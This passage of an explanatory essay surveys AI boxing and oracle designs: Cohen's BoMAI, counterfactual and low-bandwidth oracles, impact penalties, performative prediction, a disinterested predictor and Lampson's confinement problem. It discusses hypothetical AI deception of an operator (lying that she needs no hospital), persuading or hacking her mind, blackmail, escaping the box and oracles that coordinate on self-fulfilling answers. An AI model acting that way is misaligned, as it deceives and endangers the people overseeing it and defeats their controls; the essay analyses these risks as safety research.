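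AI's text → operator → something she starts outside → memory cell → reward

If BoMAI planned with the second model, it would have a reason to trick the operator into leaving the room and then starting a process that altered the cell. It would then be trying to influence the outside world through her, although its designers' causal graph contains no such incentive. Cohen and colleagues take this as a general warning that good properties of a causal diagram do not by themselves show that an agent in the situation it represents will behave well.

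A commenter in the 2019 discussion described a similar route, in which BoMAI's text might lead someone to rerun the same episode many times with high rewards. Any given run, including the current one, would then be more likely to be a well-rewarded one. Cohen answered that this has the same form as the memory example, because the operator would have to leave the room to arrange the reruns.

The AI's incentives thus depend on what its model contains, but its actions affect the world as it really is, including in ways the model leaves out. Another commenter wondered whether the box needs to work, or whether it would be enough for the AI to believe that it does. That false belief might remove the AI's incentive to reach outside, but a leaky box would still let accidental effects out.

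### The theorem

To rule out models like the second one, Cohen and colleagues first define what they want. A world-model takes a sequence of actions and gives probabilities for the replies and rewards that follow. A real-world feature F is any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the state of the world, such as the number the operator types. A world-model "models" F if, for every possible sequence of actions, it gives the rewards exactly the probabilities that the values of F would really have. Maximising reward in the model is then the same as maximising F in the world. The definition follows:

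A world-model is benign if it models some feature F whose value at each step of episode i does not causally depend on any outside-world feature that the AI's actions in that episode affect.

The number the operator types meets this condition, but the number that ends up in the memory cell does not, because events outside can change it. The definition excludes routes through the outside world but permits any route through the operator's mind.

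The next step is to make BoMAI prefer benign models, and Cohen and colleagues do this by limiting memory. Each model is a computer program that has ℓ cells of memory to use during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Since nothing outside can affect the room while the door is closed, an accurate program can leave the outside world frozen until the episode ends and bring it up to date afterwards. A program whose rewards depend on later outside events can't wait, because it has to produce the rewards during the episode. It must work out those events in advance, in the small memory. BoMAI's initial confidence in a model falls with the memory it needs:

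initial weight ∝ β^ℓ, where 0 < β < 1

With β = 0.5, for example, ten extra cells make a model's initial weight about a thousand times smaller, other things being equal. A smaller β penalises memory more.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) revise this rule in a later version of the paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. They also count the program's internal states, because doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding a memory cell.

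The theorem rests on the Space Requirements Assumption. Write μ for the true environment, ν for a world-model and Space for the memory that a model uses during an episode. Let d(μ, ν) be the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and ν give to any future event, given how BoMAI behaves. The assumption is that, for a small enough ε and with probability 1, the following holds in every episode:

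if ν is not benign and d(μ, ν) ≤ ε, then Space(ν) > Space(μ)

A very accurate model that includes the forbidden route needs more memory than the true model, because it has to represent events outside the room as well as inside it.

The Eventual Benignity theorem then states:

lim (β→0) P[there is an episode i₀ such that BoMAI's chosen model is benign in every episode i > i₀] = 1

By setting a severe enough penalty, the designers can make it as close to certain as they like that BoMAI will eventually plan only with benign models.

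The proof first shows that the model BoMAI chooses eventually becomes ε-accurate and stays that way, because the true environment is among the models BoMAI considers. If β is small enough, the chosen model will probably also end up using no more than Space(μ) memory, since larger models start with so little weight that they are unlikely to overtake smaller ones by predicting well. By the assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than μ. So once the chosen model is accurate and stays within Space(μ), it must be benign.

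Whether the design works now depends mostly on the assumption, and the evidence for that assumption is thin. For each of ten simulated environments on a public leaderboard, Cohen and colleagues took the smallest neural network that had scored above the median. Environments with more variables tended to need wider networks, with widths ranging from 8 to 1,600 units. The pattern is loose, since two walking-robot tasks have 24 variables each and one used a network four times as wide as the other. The assumption also compares a model of a room with a model of the same room plus the world outside it, and they had found no data on such comparisons. They present the exercise as a sign that the assumption can be tested, and do not claim to have settled it.

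The theorem also doesn't establish when episode i₀ arrives. Before then, BoMAI might plan with a model that isn't benign, and a commenter in 2019 pointed out that one such episode could be enough for a disaster. Cohen and colleagues give a plausible informal argument, but no proof, that BoMAI should learn very early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees, to make elaborate plans for it.

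### A medical question

The sharpest objections in 2019 concerned the operator, not the mathematics. The computer engineer Wei Dai imagined the operator describing some symptoms and asking BoMAI whether she needs emergency treatment. If BoMAI truthfully answers yes, she leaves for the hospital and the remaining rewards are zero, so BoMAI answers no.

With the figures above, if she asks at step 30, BoMAI earns 18 by telling the truth and 60 by lying. The lie has a serious outside effect, since she doesn't get treatment. BoMAI's only incentive is to keep her in the room, regardless of her health or the hospital, but staying there harms someone who needs a hospital. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because the lie affects the reward only through the operator.

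Cohen conceded that he had been "a bit sloppy" in claiming that BoMAI would do whatever task people wanted. The operator has to be able to turn the task into a reward without leaving the room. She can reward an answer for sounding plausible, but to reward it for being true, she has to be able to check it from there.

Dai later noticed a partial fix. The operator could type a single reward for the whole episode at any time, and Cohen agreed that entering it could end the episode. BoMAI would then gain nothing by keeping her there, though it could still earn more reward by giving whichever diagnosis she most liked to hear.

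### Winning the operator over

Dai also objected to Cohen calling the AI "benign", because it would hack the operator's mind if doing so were possible and brought the maximum reward. Cohen accepted that the design gives no guarantee about what happens to the operator. The published version calls the AI "unambitious", a word that came up in the same exchange, and uses "benign" only for world-models.

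Dai worried less about anything like hypnosis than about ordinary persuasion. BoMAI might convince the operator of a world view that implied she should be very generous to it, or give her a series of answers that felt extremely insightful. She might then leave the room wanting to share these ideas. If they were bad but very persuasive, they could spread widely and do lasting damage to humanity's prospects, even though BoMAI had chosen them only for their effect on her.

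Cohen replied that nothing selects for the outside effect, because BoMAI searches for texts that raise the reward. It would be surprising if a text chosen for that purpose also happened to cause a catastrophe. He thought there might well be pressure to make the operator devoted to BoMAI, but most people with an unusual motive can't take over the world, and BoMAI has no reason to teach her how. He compared the situation to the first nuclear explosion, when people were right to ask whether an unprecedented temperature might ignite the atmosphere. A very capable AI might produce unprecedented states of mind, and it would be right to ask about those too. But nobody could rule out every outside effect in advance, and he added that "these side effects are the only reason it's useful".

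Both men agreed that a superintelligence that set out to spread a harmful idea would probably succeed, but they disagreed about how likely one is to spread such an idea by accident. Cohen's argument works well against very specific outcomes, such as the operator leaving with a plan to build a particular weapon. It is weaker against outcomes that tend to accompany a high reward. An idea that grips an intelligent operator in a closed room may, for the same reasons, grip the people she repeats it to. The system's benefits depend on a similar correlation. Cohen noted that the paper implicitly assumes that technological progress outside the room goes along with the operator's satisfaction inside it. Someone who expects useful side effects to follow from her satisfaction needs a further reason to think that harmful ones will not.

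The easier the operator is to persuade compared with the task, the more often BoMAI would try to win her over. One commenter saw a greater than 90% chance that hypnosis or something similar would be the best way to earn reward if the conversations and answers were long enough. Another concluded that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than hacking its operator. Cohen expected hacking her to be harder than most tasks. If it turned out to be easy, the designers could change the set-up, for example by adding a second person who watches the operator for signs of hypnosis and can end the episode.

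Dai thought repeated repairs would make things worse in one respect. If the designers block each form of mind-hacking they discover and then try again, they work through the possible forms, one of which might be catastrophic. He expected abandoning the design after the first failure to be less dangerous. Cohen wasn't convinced, and the discussion ended there.

A different commenter argued that BoMAI is safe because its operator is easy to win over. As long as BoMAI has an easy way to get full reward, it has no use for anything more difficult. If the operator is hard to persuade and reluctant to give high rewards, BoMAI has a reason to look for other routes, including physical ones through the walls. Cohen thought the safety comes instead from BoMAI having no goals in the outside world, which holds if and only if the box is secure. The commenter didn't trust any box that much, since it might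 leak in ways nobody has thought of, and the computer needs power and the room needs cooling and fresh air. The disagreement matters because a leak would let BoMAI's texts affect the outside world and, through it, the current rewards, which would restore BoMAI's incentive to influence the outside world.

### Threats

BoMAI could also try to blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside unless she gives it high rewards. It would have no incentive to call off the threat, because it wouldn't care whether the damage happened. Cohen and colleagues consider this more serious than ordinary deception, but they doubt that such a threat could be credible. BoMAI can reach the outside world only by getting the operator to act for it, so she can defeat any threat by leaving and doing nothing.

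This answer has a drawback, because an operator who does nothing outside also gets no use from anything she has learned. It also works best when she knows she is under threat. Cohen and colleagues allow that she might become BoMAI's agent unknowingly, in which case she wouldn't know there was anything to refrain from.

### Convincing answers and correct ones

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano won a prize for distinguishing answers that look good to a human from answers that are good. He expected people who relied on BoMAI for advice to fall behind others whose AI advisers worked under fewer restrictions. Cohen and colleagues accept the distinction and say that BoMAI has an incentive to be correct only as far as the operator can recognise a correct answer.

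They think that people could fix this by trial and error, because a wrong answer from an unambitious AI is not a catastrophe. Operators who discover that a proposal was faulty can return with a better understanding of the problem. In the next episode they can ask for the best argument that a new proposal will fail, and so become better judges with each round. Dai objected that BoMAI would also choose the counter-argument because it sounded good. The operators would then need a counter-argument to that one, and so on, and the tree of arguments would grow exponentially. Cohen accepted the exponential growth but expected operators' ability to dismiss bad reasoning to improve faster than their tendency to dismiss good reasoning.

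In the 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues add two variants intended to produce correct answers. In the first, two AIs in the room argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question in front of the operator. Both lose if the door opens before the debate ends, so neither has an incentive to seize power outside and settle the question in its own favour.

In the second, the operator talks with BoMAI, then reads a description of an event and types how probable she thinks it is, instead of typing a reward. BoMAI's score is the logarithm of her probability if the event happens, and the logarithm of one minus her probability if it doesn't. Moving her from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score from about −0.69 to −0.11 if the event happens but lowers it to about −2.30 if it doesn't, so BoMAI loses score by convincing her of something false.

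Because outside events now decide the score, BoMAI could again have an incentive to influence them. Cohen and colleagues prevent this by having BoMAI predict the record of what happened using a model that treats the record as a sequence unaffected by BoMAI's actions. The scoring rule also has to be chosen carefully. In 2019, Cohen described an early form of this idea in which the questions were about whether particular drugs would work. He thought that under the obvious scoring rule, the AI would tell the operator to predict failure every time, because most drugs fail.

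This variant still needs the locked room. Without it, BoMAI could earn a better score by gaining power outside and replacing the operator with someone better at predicting.

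## Oracles whose answers are unread, restricted or compared with a human's

Cohen's design keeps the operator in a sealed room so that nothing she does after leaving it can affect the current rewards. Most people would rather read an oracle's answers outside such a room. If they do, even a perfectly boxed oracle affects the world through its answers, as Armstrong and O'Rourke observed. An oracle whose reward depends on what happens next then has an incentive to use that effect. Other proposals leave the operator outside and instead change which answers earn a reward, which answers the oracle may give, or what its keepers compare its message with.

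### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

An oracle can be trained by waiting for the outcome and rewarding it for being right, but this goes wrong when its answer helps to decide the outcome. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an oracle that predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If people trust the oracle enough, the prediction may quickly bankrupt the company, and the oracle then receives the full reward for accuracy.

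Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, an early draft of his paper with O'Rourke, proposes a remedy called the counterfactual oracle. It works like this:

1. The operator asks about a number F that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle produces its answer, o.
3. A random process decides whether an "erasure event" E happens. Its probability is low.
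4. If E doesn't happen, the oracle gets a reward of 0, its episode ends, and the operator reads the answer.
5. If E does happen, nobody ever reads the answer. A sealed system stores it, waits for the true value of F and then rewards the oracle for how close it came.

As a formula, the reward is:

R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected score is highest when o equals the expected value of F. A common choice is S = −(F − o)². Its expected value is:

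−(variance of F) − (expected value of F − o)²

When nobody reads the answer, the oracle can't change the variance or the expected value of F, so the best it can do is answer with the expected value, which makes the second term zero.

Because of I_E, only the situations with an erasure matter to the reward, so the relevant quantity is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. This doesn't depend on which answer the oracle gives. The best answer is therefore:

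o = E(F | E)

Suppose the oracle knows an argument that would convince the operator to open the box. It gains nothing by putting the argument in its answer, because either nobody reads the answer or the operator reads it after the reward is fixed at 0. As with BoMAI, the design removes the incentive to influence the world through the operator, but an answer that is read can still have that influence.

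### A company that would have earned 6

Armstrong tested the design on 26 imaginary companies, one for each letter of the alphabet. Their average profits run from 23 for company A down to −2 for company Z, with some random variation each time. The oracle was a small neural network that predicted the profit of a randomly chosen company. When people read the prediction, it partly came true:

profit once read = 0.7 × unread profit + 0.6 × prediction

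The network learned only from the erased episodes. Its error on those episodes fell with training, while its error on published predictions levelled off at a higher value. The formula implies that an oracle that knew every company's average unread profit would have a mean squared error of 1 on erased predictions and about 15.5 on published ones.

Suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody read the prediction. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, and once people read that prediction, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would look for a number that stays correct after people have read it. That number is 10.5, the solution to o = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o.

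| Prediction | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit once people read it | Change through readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 (counterfactual oracle) | 6 | 7.8 | +1.8 |
| 10.5 (accurate when read) | 6 | 10.5 | +4.5 |

The counterfactual design cuts the effect through readers from 4.5 to 1.8. Only the prediction in the first row has no effect, and it is wrong whether or not anyone reads it. If keepers penalised an oracle for every effect on readers, the oracle would have a reason to give that useless answer.

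Armstrong remarks that the oracle can never correctly predict a published profit unless the profit is 0. This is true of an oracle that reports the profit that would occur if its prediction went unread, but for this company a published prediction of 10.5 would be correct.

The choice of scoring rule also matters when predictions are published. Armstrong's general recipe for proper scoring rules can produce 2oF − o², which differs from −(F − o)² only by F². An unread oracle can't affect F², so both rules lead it to answer 6. If its predictions are published, −(F − o)² leads it to answer 10.5. Under 2oF − o², its expected score for this company is 8.4o + 0.2o², which keeps growing with o, so the oracle would have an incentive to predict the largest profit that readers would still respond to.

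### The same design as a twin network

Everitt and colleagues draw the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, a causal graph that contains two copies of the world with the same background conditions. People read the answer in one copy and not in the other. For the company, the graph has these routes:

answer → readers → actual profit

background conditions → actual profit

background conditions → unread profit → reward

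answer → reward

The answer affects the actual profit, but no arrow leads from the actual profit to the reward. The answer's effects occur in the first copy of the world, while the reward comes from the second.

A real training procedure can't observe both copies, so the erasure event makes the procedure alternate between them. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out that whenever the oracle has an incentive to influence the world, it has no means of doing so.

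If the oracle's answer is erased for one question in 100, the operator loses that answer, and the oracle learns only from that question. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, avoids losing any answers by moving the erasure into the oracle's model of the world. In that model people always see a blank screen, and the oracle works out which answer would best describe what happens next. It then shows that answer to real people. But the oracle's records contain no blank screens, so it has to predict how people would react to something it has never observed. Holtman suggests using records of times when people received an answer to some unrelated question, since such an answer tells them as little about the current question as a blank screen would.

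*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a third version, in which people commit to ignoring a predictor's output whenever a truly random number comes out a certain way, and then ask the predictor about the case in which it does. A deceptive system couldn't manipulate the number. According to the paper, the incentive could still return, for example if the predictor cares about more than the current question.

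### Warnings, repeated questions and second oracles

A prediction of what would happen if nobody read it can be exactly what the operator needs. Suppose she asks how many patients a batch of medicine will harm, and the oracle answers 400 on that assumption. She recalls the batch and it harms nobody, so the prediction doesn't come true, but it was a good warning. Holtman makes the general point that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating predictions.

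An oracle whose answer has to be right after people read it may have no correct answer to give. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing always keeps infections low. A forecast above one half then leads to few infections, and any other forecast leads to many, so every forecast is wrong. A conditional forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it avoids the problem, because both parts stay true whatever the policy makers decide.

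Here the forecaster describes the options and the reader chooses, but only the forecast for the option she chooses can be checked against what happens. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that a forecaster can therefore influence the choice by misreporting, even though the arrangement looks like a good model of informing someone. Suppose one policy has a predictable result and the other is a coin toss. The forecaster has a higher expected score if people choose the first. It can describe the second as a disaster, and nobody will find out that this was false. As a remedy, the paper proposes making several forecasters compete so that one's gain is another's loss. As a group, they then gain nothing from a more predictable world.

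The counterfactual oracle avoids this particular trick but can answer only certain questions. An automatic system must be able to measure F after an erasure. This works for profits, prices and whether an event happened, but not for "Which of these proofs is the most illuminating?", because no human judge may see the answer. Armstrong says the operator could supply part of the measurement herself, without knowing the prediction, but that this would take great discipline.

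She also has to wait before asking again after an erasure. If she asks again right away, the world in which nobody reads the first answer becomes one in which she soon reads a second. Her actions in those rare cases determine the answers she gets in all the others.

Holtman repeats a related objection from Armstrong and O'Rourke's work, that people who see a blank screen may turn to a second oracle. Suppose that, in the company example, two counterfactual oracles with separate erasure events both get the question, and people who lose one answer read the other. When the first oracle's answer is missing, the profit is 0.7 × 6 plus 0.6 times the second oracle's prediction. Each oracle's best answer therefore depends on the other's. If the chance of losing both answers is negligible, the only stable pair of predictions is 10.5 and 10.5. The two oracles would together produce this self-fulfilling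 number even though neither is rewarded for published predictions.

Using one erasure event for both oracles solves this, because the unread world then contains neither answer and both oracles predict 6. But someone has to know about every oracle people might consult and connect them all to the same event.

### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong's other design lets people read every answer but restricts what the oracle can choose. He calls it the on-policy oracle in his 2017 draft and later the low-bandwidth oracle. As a worst case, he assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it earns the highest reward by escaping, and that some argument would convince the operator, Alice, to release it.

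Such an argument is hard to model, so he replaces it with a secret key. An eavesdropper, Eve, stands for the person Alice would become after hearing the argument. Eve sees every message Alice receives, and the oracle escapes if Eve learns the key. If each permitted answer carries less information than the key, no single answer can convey the key.

Alice therefore writes a list of answers, and the oracle picks one. The size of this choice is normally measured in bits. An answer of k bits selects one of 2^k possibilities, so 5 bits select one of 32 and 10 bits select one of 1,024.

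An oracle that answers with k bits can make a later event at most 2^k times as likely as it would be if the answer were drawn at random from the same list. This assumes that readers react to each answer in the same way however it was chosen. The limit holds because the event's probability under the random draw is the average of its probabilities under the 2^k possible answers, and none of these can be more than 2^k times the average. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance under the random draw, an oracle with 5 bits can raise this to at most 32 in a million, and one with 10 bits to about one in a thousand.

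As with the one-word warning about the medicine, this doesn't limit how large the consequences are. If a government has promised to evacuate a city when the oracle answers yes, a random draw already gives the evacuation a 50% chance, so the oracle only doubles that chance. The limit is tight only for events that would be very unlikely under a random answer, such as an operator being persuaded by a long, carefully written argument. It isn't tight when an operator follows a recommendation from a list she wrote herself.

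Armstrong's second experiment with the companies shows the same thing on a smaller scale. The network receives a list of 14 companies and names the one it expects to be most profitable, a choice of less than 4 bits. In one version, people react to the answer, so naming a company adds 10 to its profit if its letter has an odd-numbered place in the alphabet (A, C, E and so on) and subtracts 10 if the place is even-numbered.

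Suppose the list contains B, C, E, G, I and K but not A, and its other companies are less profitable. If the oracle stayed silent, B would do best, with an average profit of 22. If the oracle names B, B's profit falls to 12 and the answer is wrong. If it names K, K's profit rises from 13 to 23 and beats B's. C, E, G and I would also become correct answers if the oracle named them. An oracle rewarded for being right would therefore avoid B and could choose any of these five companies, with large effects on whichever one it chose.

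Armstrong recommends questions for which this can't happen. He calls a question "top-answer-preserving" if the answer that is best when the oracle stays silent is still best after the oracle has given it. But Alice can't know that a question has this property unless she already knows something about how readers will react.

In return, she can ask questions that the counterfactual oracle can't easily handle. She could list a thousand research projects and ask which is the most likely to succeed, which needs an answer of only about 10 bits. She then funds the oracle's choice and another project drawn at random, and rewards the oracle if its choice does better in her judgment, which may be quite subjective.

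Nobody knows whether 10 bits is safe. Armstrong thinks the smallest dangerous message could be very short if the box has a technical flaw, or very long if the oracle must convince a large group of sceptical people who can each veto its release.

### Two safe answers can add up to an unsafe one

Suppose the shortest argument that would persuade Alice takes 8 bits. One 5-bit answer is too short to convey it, but two have 10 bits, which is enough. In terms of the random draw, one answer can make an event up to 32 times more likely, and two can make it up to 1,024 times more likely.

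Armstrong's example has a 6-bit key and a hundred doors, with a prize behind one and traps behind the rest. An answer naming a door could convey the whole key, because there are 100 possible answers and only 64 possible keys. So Alice asks one oracle for the first digit of the door's number and another for the second. Each has only ten possible answers, which is too few to convey the key but enough to convey half of it. Alice has to read both digits before she can open a door, so Eve has the whole key before either oracle receives its reward.

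The two oracles don't need to communicate. The second has an incentive to supply the missing half if it expects the first half to be there already, and a capable first oracle can predict this.

Armstrong's solution is to check and reward each answer before asking for the next. If there are ten doors with ten more behind each, Alice can go through the first door and find a sign confirming that she chose correctly. She then rewards the first oracle, which ends its episode, before consulting the second, so the first oracle could gain nothing from a later escape. This works only for questions that people can break into small parts and check one at a time, which excludes many of the questions they would want to ask a superhuman adviser.

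If Alice skips this precaution, the two answers together cause the release, so a footprint defined for each answer separately will not include it.

### What someone else in the box would have sent

Armstrong and Levinstein reach the problem of messages from the opposite direction. Their AI pays a penalty for making the world different from one in which it never started. It maximises:

U = u − μR

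Here u measures the AI's success at its task, R measures its impact, and μ sets how heavily the impact counts. If the penalty applied to messages, the AI might have to stay silent. Even the news that it had done something might spread and affect research, the economy or philosophy. Reducing μ step by step until the AI does something useful is risky, because its behaviour might jump from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

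Their simplest solution is to exempt the message. They compare a world in which the AI sends message O with one in which the AI is off but the same message comes out anyway. A device that emits random text makes the second world possible, although extremely unlikely. Whatever readers do because of O happens in both worlds, so it adds nothing to the penalty. The AI can't build machines or spread copies of itself by any route other than the message, but it may write anything. Effects through people therefore don't count under this solution. Armstrong and Levinstein call the message an "unsafe output channel" and say it can still be very dangerous.

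The paper then considers a stricter baseline, in which another author in the box writes a message if the AI doesn't start. This author could be a chatbot, a simulated human brain or a real person. A footnote raises the question of whether the person should be about to die or sworn to eternal silence, so that nobody learns afterwards who wrote the message. Under this baseline, a coherent message is no evidence that the AI is on, and the effect of the AI's message on readers counts only as far as it differs from the effect of the other author's message.

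With a human author, this baseline fits some common intuitions about advice. If a chemist in the box would also have reported the contaminated medicine, the recall doesn't count as part of the AI's impact. But if only the AI could have found the contamination, its warning has a large impact and the penalty discourages it. The rule therefore pushes the AI to imitate the other author perfectly and do nothing more, as Armstrong and Levinstein recognise, and such an oracle is no more useful than the person it replaces.

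The human baseline isn't obviously safe either. In the role-play games, people typing as the AI sometimes persuaded gatekeepers to open the box. If the person in the box might do the same, the baseline includes some chance of release, and an AI that got out as often and by the same means would have no measured impact. Using a chatbot that always kept to the subject as the baseline would avoid this problem but leave even less room for useful answers.

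To get something better than imitation, Armstrong and Levinstein compare worlds that share a good result instead of a message. In their example, an AI gives stock market advice, and its owners announce that the advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold after a year. The AI must then have a low impact compared with a world in which it was off, somebody else's message came out, and the owners got rich by luck and made the same announcement.

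This is safe only if the result could realistically have happened by luck. In one version, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random choice replaces its recommendation if the AI is off. The announcement now means that the recommended stock beat all the others, which a random choice would achieve one time in a thousand. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the AI as a "probability pump", because it makes likely what could have happened anyway. Choosing among a thousand options conveys about 10 bits, so this is close to the low-bandwidth oracle, with the penalty blocking other routes of influence. If the shared result were almost impossible without the AI, the comparison world would be strange too, and resembling it would be weak evidence of safety.

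The announcement is a safe test of success only because the comparison comes from a world without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that giving the AI the goal of making the announcement happen would be very dangerous, since there are many ways to get people to announce something.

Low-impact AIs can also have a large effect when combined. In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, a laser could deflect an asteroid approaching the Earth. One AI calculates the horizontal coordinate for aiming the laser and another calculates the vertical one. Each AI's goal depends only on worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI has a low impact by its own measure. When both are on, they save the planet. Armstrong and Levinstein present this as a way to get large benefits from low-impact AIs, but they also list unintended combinations among the known problems of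 their approach.

### Predictions that change what they predict

None of this depends on a superintelligence. Statisticians use the term "performative prediction" for forecasts that influence their own outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a paper on detecting this effect by deliberately intervening, gives the example of a lender who predicts that an applicant will become insolvent and refuses the loan. The refusal may make bankruptcy more likely.

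*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the process as a loop: developers train a model, people react to it, and the data change. In the company example, developers might begin with the unread profit of 6 and then retrain on the published result each time. The predictions would be:

6 → 7.8 → 8.88 → 9.53 → 9.92 → … → 10.5

The sequence approaches the self-fulfilling answer even though nobody intended this and the model never planned anything. Training only on erased episodes stops the sequence at the first step.

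In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how well a model can generalise when its predictions change the people in its sample, the wider population or both. In the worst case, the people in the sample make the predictions come true while the rest of the population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate where its developers check it and fails elsewhere. They also find a fundamental trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning about it. The counterfactual oracle is at one extreme of that trade-off because it learns only from the cases in which its answers changed nothing.

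Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to ever asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer. A person who has just read an answer knows that the assumption "I never learn this answer" is false, so if the outcome depends on what she believes, the answer describes a world other than the one she is in. The objection is strong for someone who has to plan for the profit that will actually occur, but weaker for the operator with the medicine, who wants to know what will happen if she does nothing.

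Another problem is that several different answers may each stay true after people read them. In Heitzig's example, a founder and her investors ask how likely her start-up is to succeed. If the oracle answers 10%, they lose heart and 10% becomes correct. If it answers 90%, they work hard, money comes in and 90% becomes correct. An answer of 80% would also stay true, but only precariously. Her question doesn't determine which number the oracle should give, so by choosing one the oracle decides something about her future. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a purely predictive system called Scientist AI, had already conceded that such a system might in effect choose freely among self-fulfilling prophecies.

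Heitzig wants to remove the choice and keep the influence, because people consult an oracle in order to be moved by its answer. His oracle reports a set of values according to a rule that its designers fix in advance. The set has to contain exactly the results that could follow if readers adopted some part of it and acted on that part, and the oracle reports the smallest set that qualifies. For an ordinary probability question, Heitzig restricts the answers to intervals and makes two assumptions:

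- A higher announced value never lowers the result.
- Announcing a range never produces a reaction outside the reactions to the single values within it.

The answer is then a range from the value with no information to the self-fulfilling value that a reader would reach by starting from the first value and asking repeatedly. For the company, the same rule gives "between 6 and 10.5".

In Heitzig's worked version of the start-up example, the chance of success is 40% if the oracle gives no answer. The reported values run from 10% to 40%, because repeated questions starting from 40% lead down to 10%. They leave out 90%, which a confident answer would have made true. A more even-handed variant reports everything from 10% to 90%, but that doesn't help the founder much. Either answer can still change what she and her investors do, though the people who chose between the two rules selected that effect,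 not the oracle.

### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the Scientist AI proposal further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want to train the system so that it is unlikely to form preferences, whereas earlier work on oracles mostly tried to confine a finished superintelligence. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and no part of its training rewards it for what happens after people read its answers. It may predict those consequences, but it never learns from them during the same training run.

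The predictor treats the release of an answer as an action with consequences. For the company, it can calculate that announcing a profit of 6 leads to an actual profit of 7.8, and that announcing 10.5 leads to 10.5. A separate program, which people can inspect, decides what to release. When several answers would each come true if released, the program chooses by written criteria, such as the lowest predicted chance of harm. Heitzig offers his rule for this step, although his rule produces a set of answers and the program releases only one.

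Before the program releases an answer, the predictor also estimates how much the release would raise the probability of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is above a threshold, the program withholds the answer. In classified computer systems, a human reviewer often makes this decision. The check counts effects through readers, which the counterfactual oracle's reward leaves out. It would let through a truthful warning about medicine, because a justified recall isn't a harm. It would treat sound and manipulative arguments alike if they led a gatekeeper to open the box, since only the predicted harm matters. But somebody has to specify the harms, and the check relies on honest estimates from the predictor whose answers it is checking.

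Bengio and colleagues therefore try to show that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that hides harm. Their central result is:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training target equally well, before training makes some more likely than others. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If one in a billion were dangerous and training could make them a thousand times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

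Those figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious harm would require the predictor to make many mistaken "safe" judgments that fit together, which is unlikely by chance. They argue that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. Both arguments are plausible for a long, complicated plot but less reassuring for a single answer that sets off a disaster because of how people react to it. The paper's guarantee also doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes, and the paper gives requirements but no finished algorithm for an essential step, turning raw text into records of who claimed what.

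The guarantee covers only one predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether it still holds when several predictors interact, as the two counterfactual oracles did when each treated the other's answer as part of the world in which its own answer goes unread.

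## Classified computer systems with a human release officer

Computers that hold military secrets must keep them from people without clearance, but someone must also be able to publish a report once it is harmless. A release officer, who is a gatekeeper in the terms used so far, reads the material and decides whether it may leave. Computer scientists have worked since the 1970s on what "secure" should mean for such systems, and their definitions apply fairly directly to a boxed AI with an operator.

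### A program that may talk only to its caller

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, imagines a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong results as evidence, but will probably never find out if it passes the data to the program's owner. The confinement problem is to run the program so that it cannot "transmit information to any other program except its caller".

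Because of the exception for the caller, the program may tell the customer anything, and confinement does not cover what the customer does next. This was reasonable, because the data belongs to the customer, who has no motive to leak it. Writers on AI boxing later adopted Lampson's word "confinement", but they worry about what the AI's caller, its operator, might do after reading its text. By Lampson's definition, an AI that could persuade any operator to do anything would still be confined.

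Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three groups:

- Storage, such as a file that another program can read later.
- Legitimate channels, such as the bill that the program's owner receives.
- Covert channels, which nobody intended for communication at all, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

Forbidding a program to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but Lampson considers this impractical because programs need the operating system. He therefore lets a confined program call programs that the customer trusts, and requires any untrusted program it calls to be confined too. If the same rule is applied to people, an operator who reads an AI's text must be either confined, as in Cohen's sealed room, or trusted, as in a classified system.

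Lampson proposes that the caller determine everything the program puts into the remaining channels. For a bill, the customer can work out the price in advance from published rates, and the owner can turn the job down. This doesn't work for advice, because an operator who could specify the answer in advance wouldn't need the AI. Lampson's easier alternative is to accept some leakage and limit the capacity of the covert channels, much as Armstrong limits the number of bits in an oracle's answer.

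Lampson also requires a confined program to keep no memory between calls. An AI's keepers can impose this rule on it, but its human operator still remembers what the AI told her in earlier sessions.

### Deleting the secret side's actions

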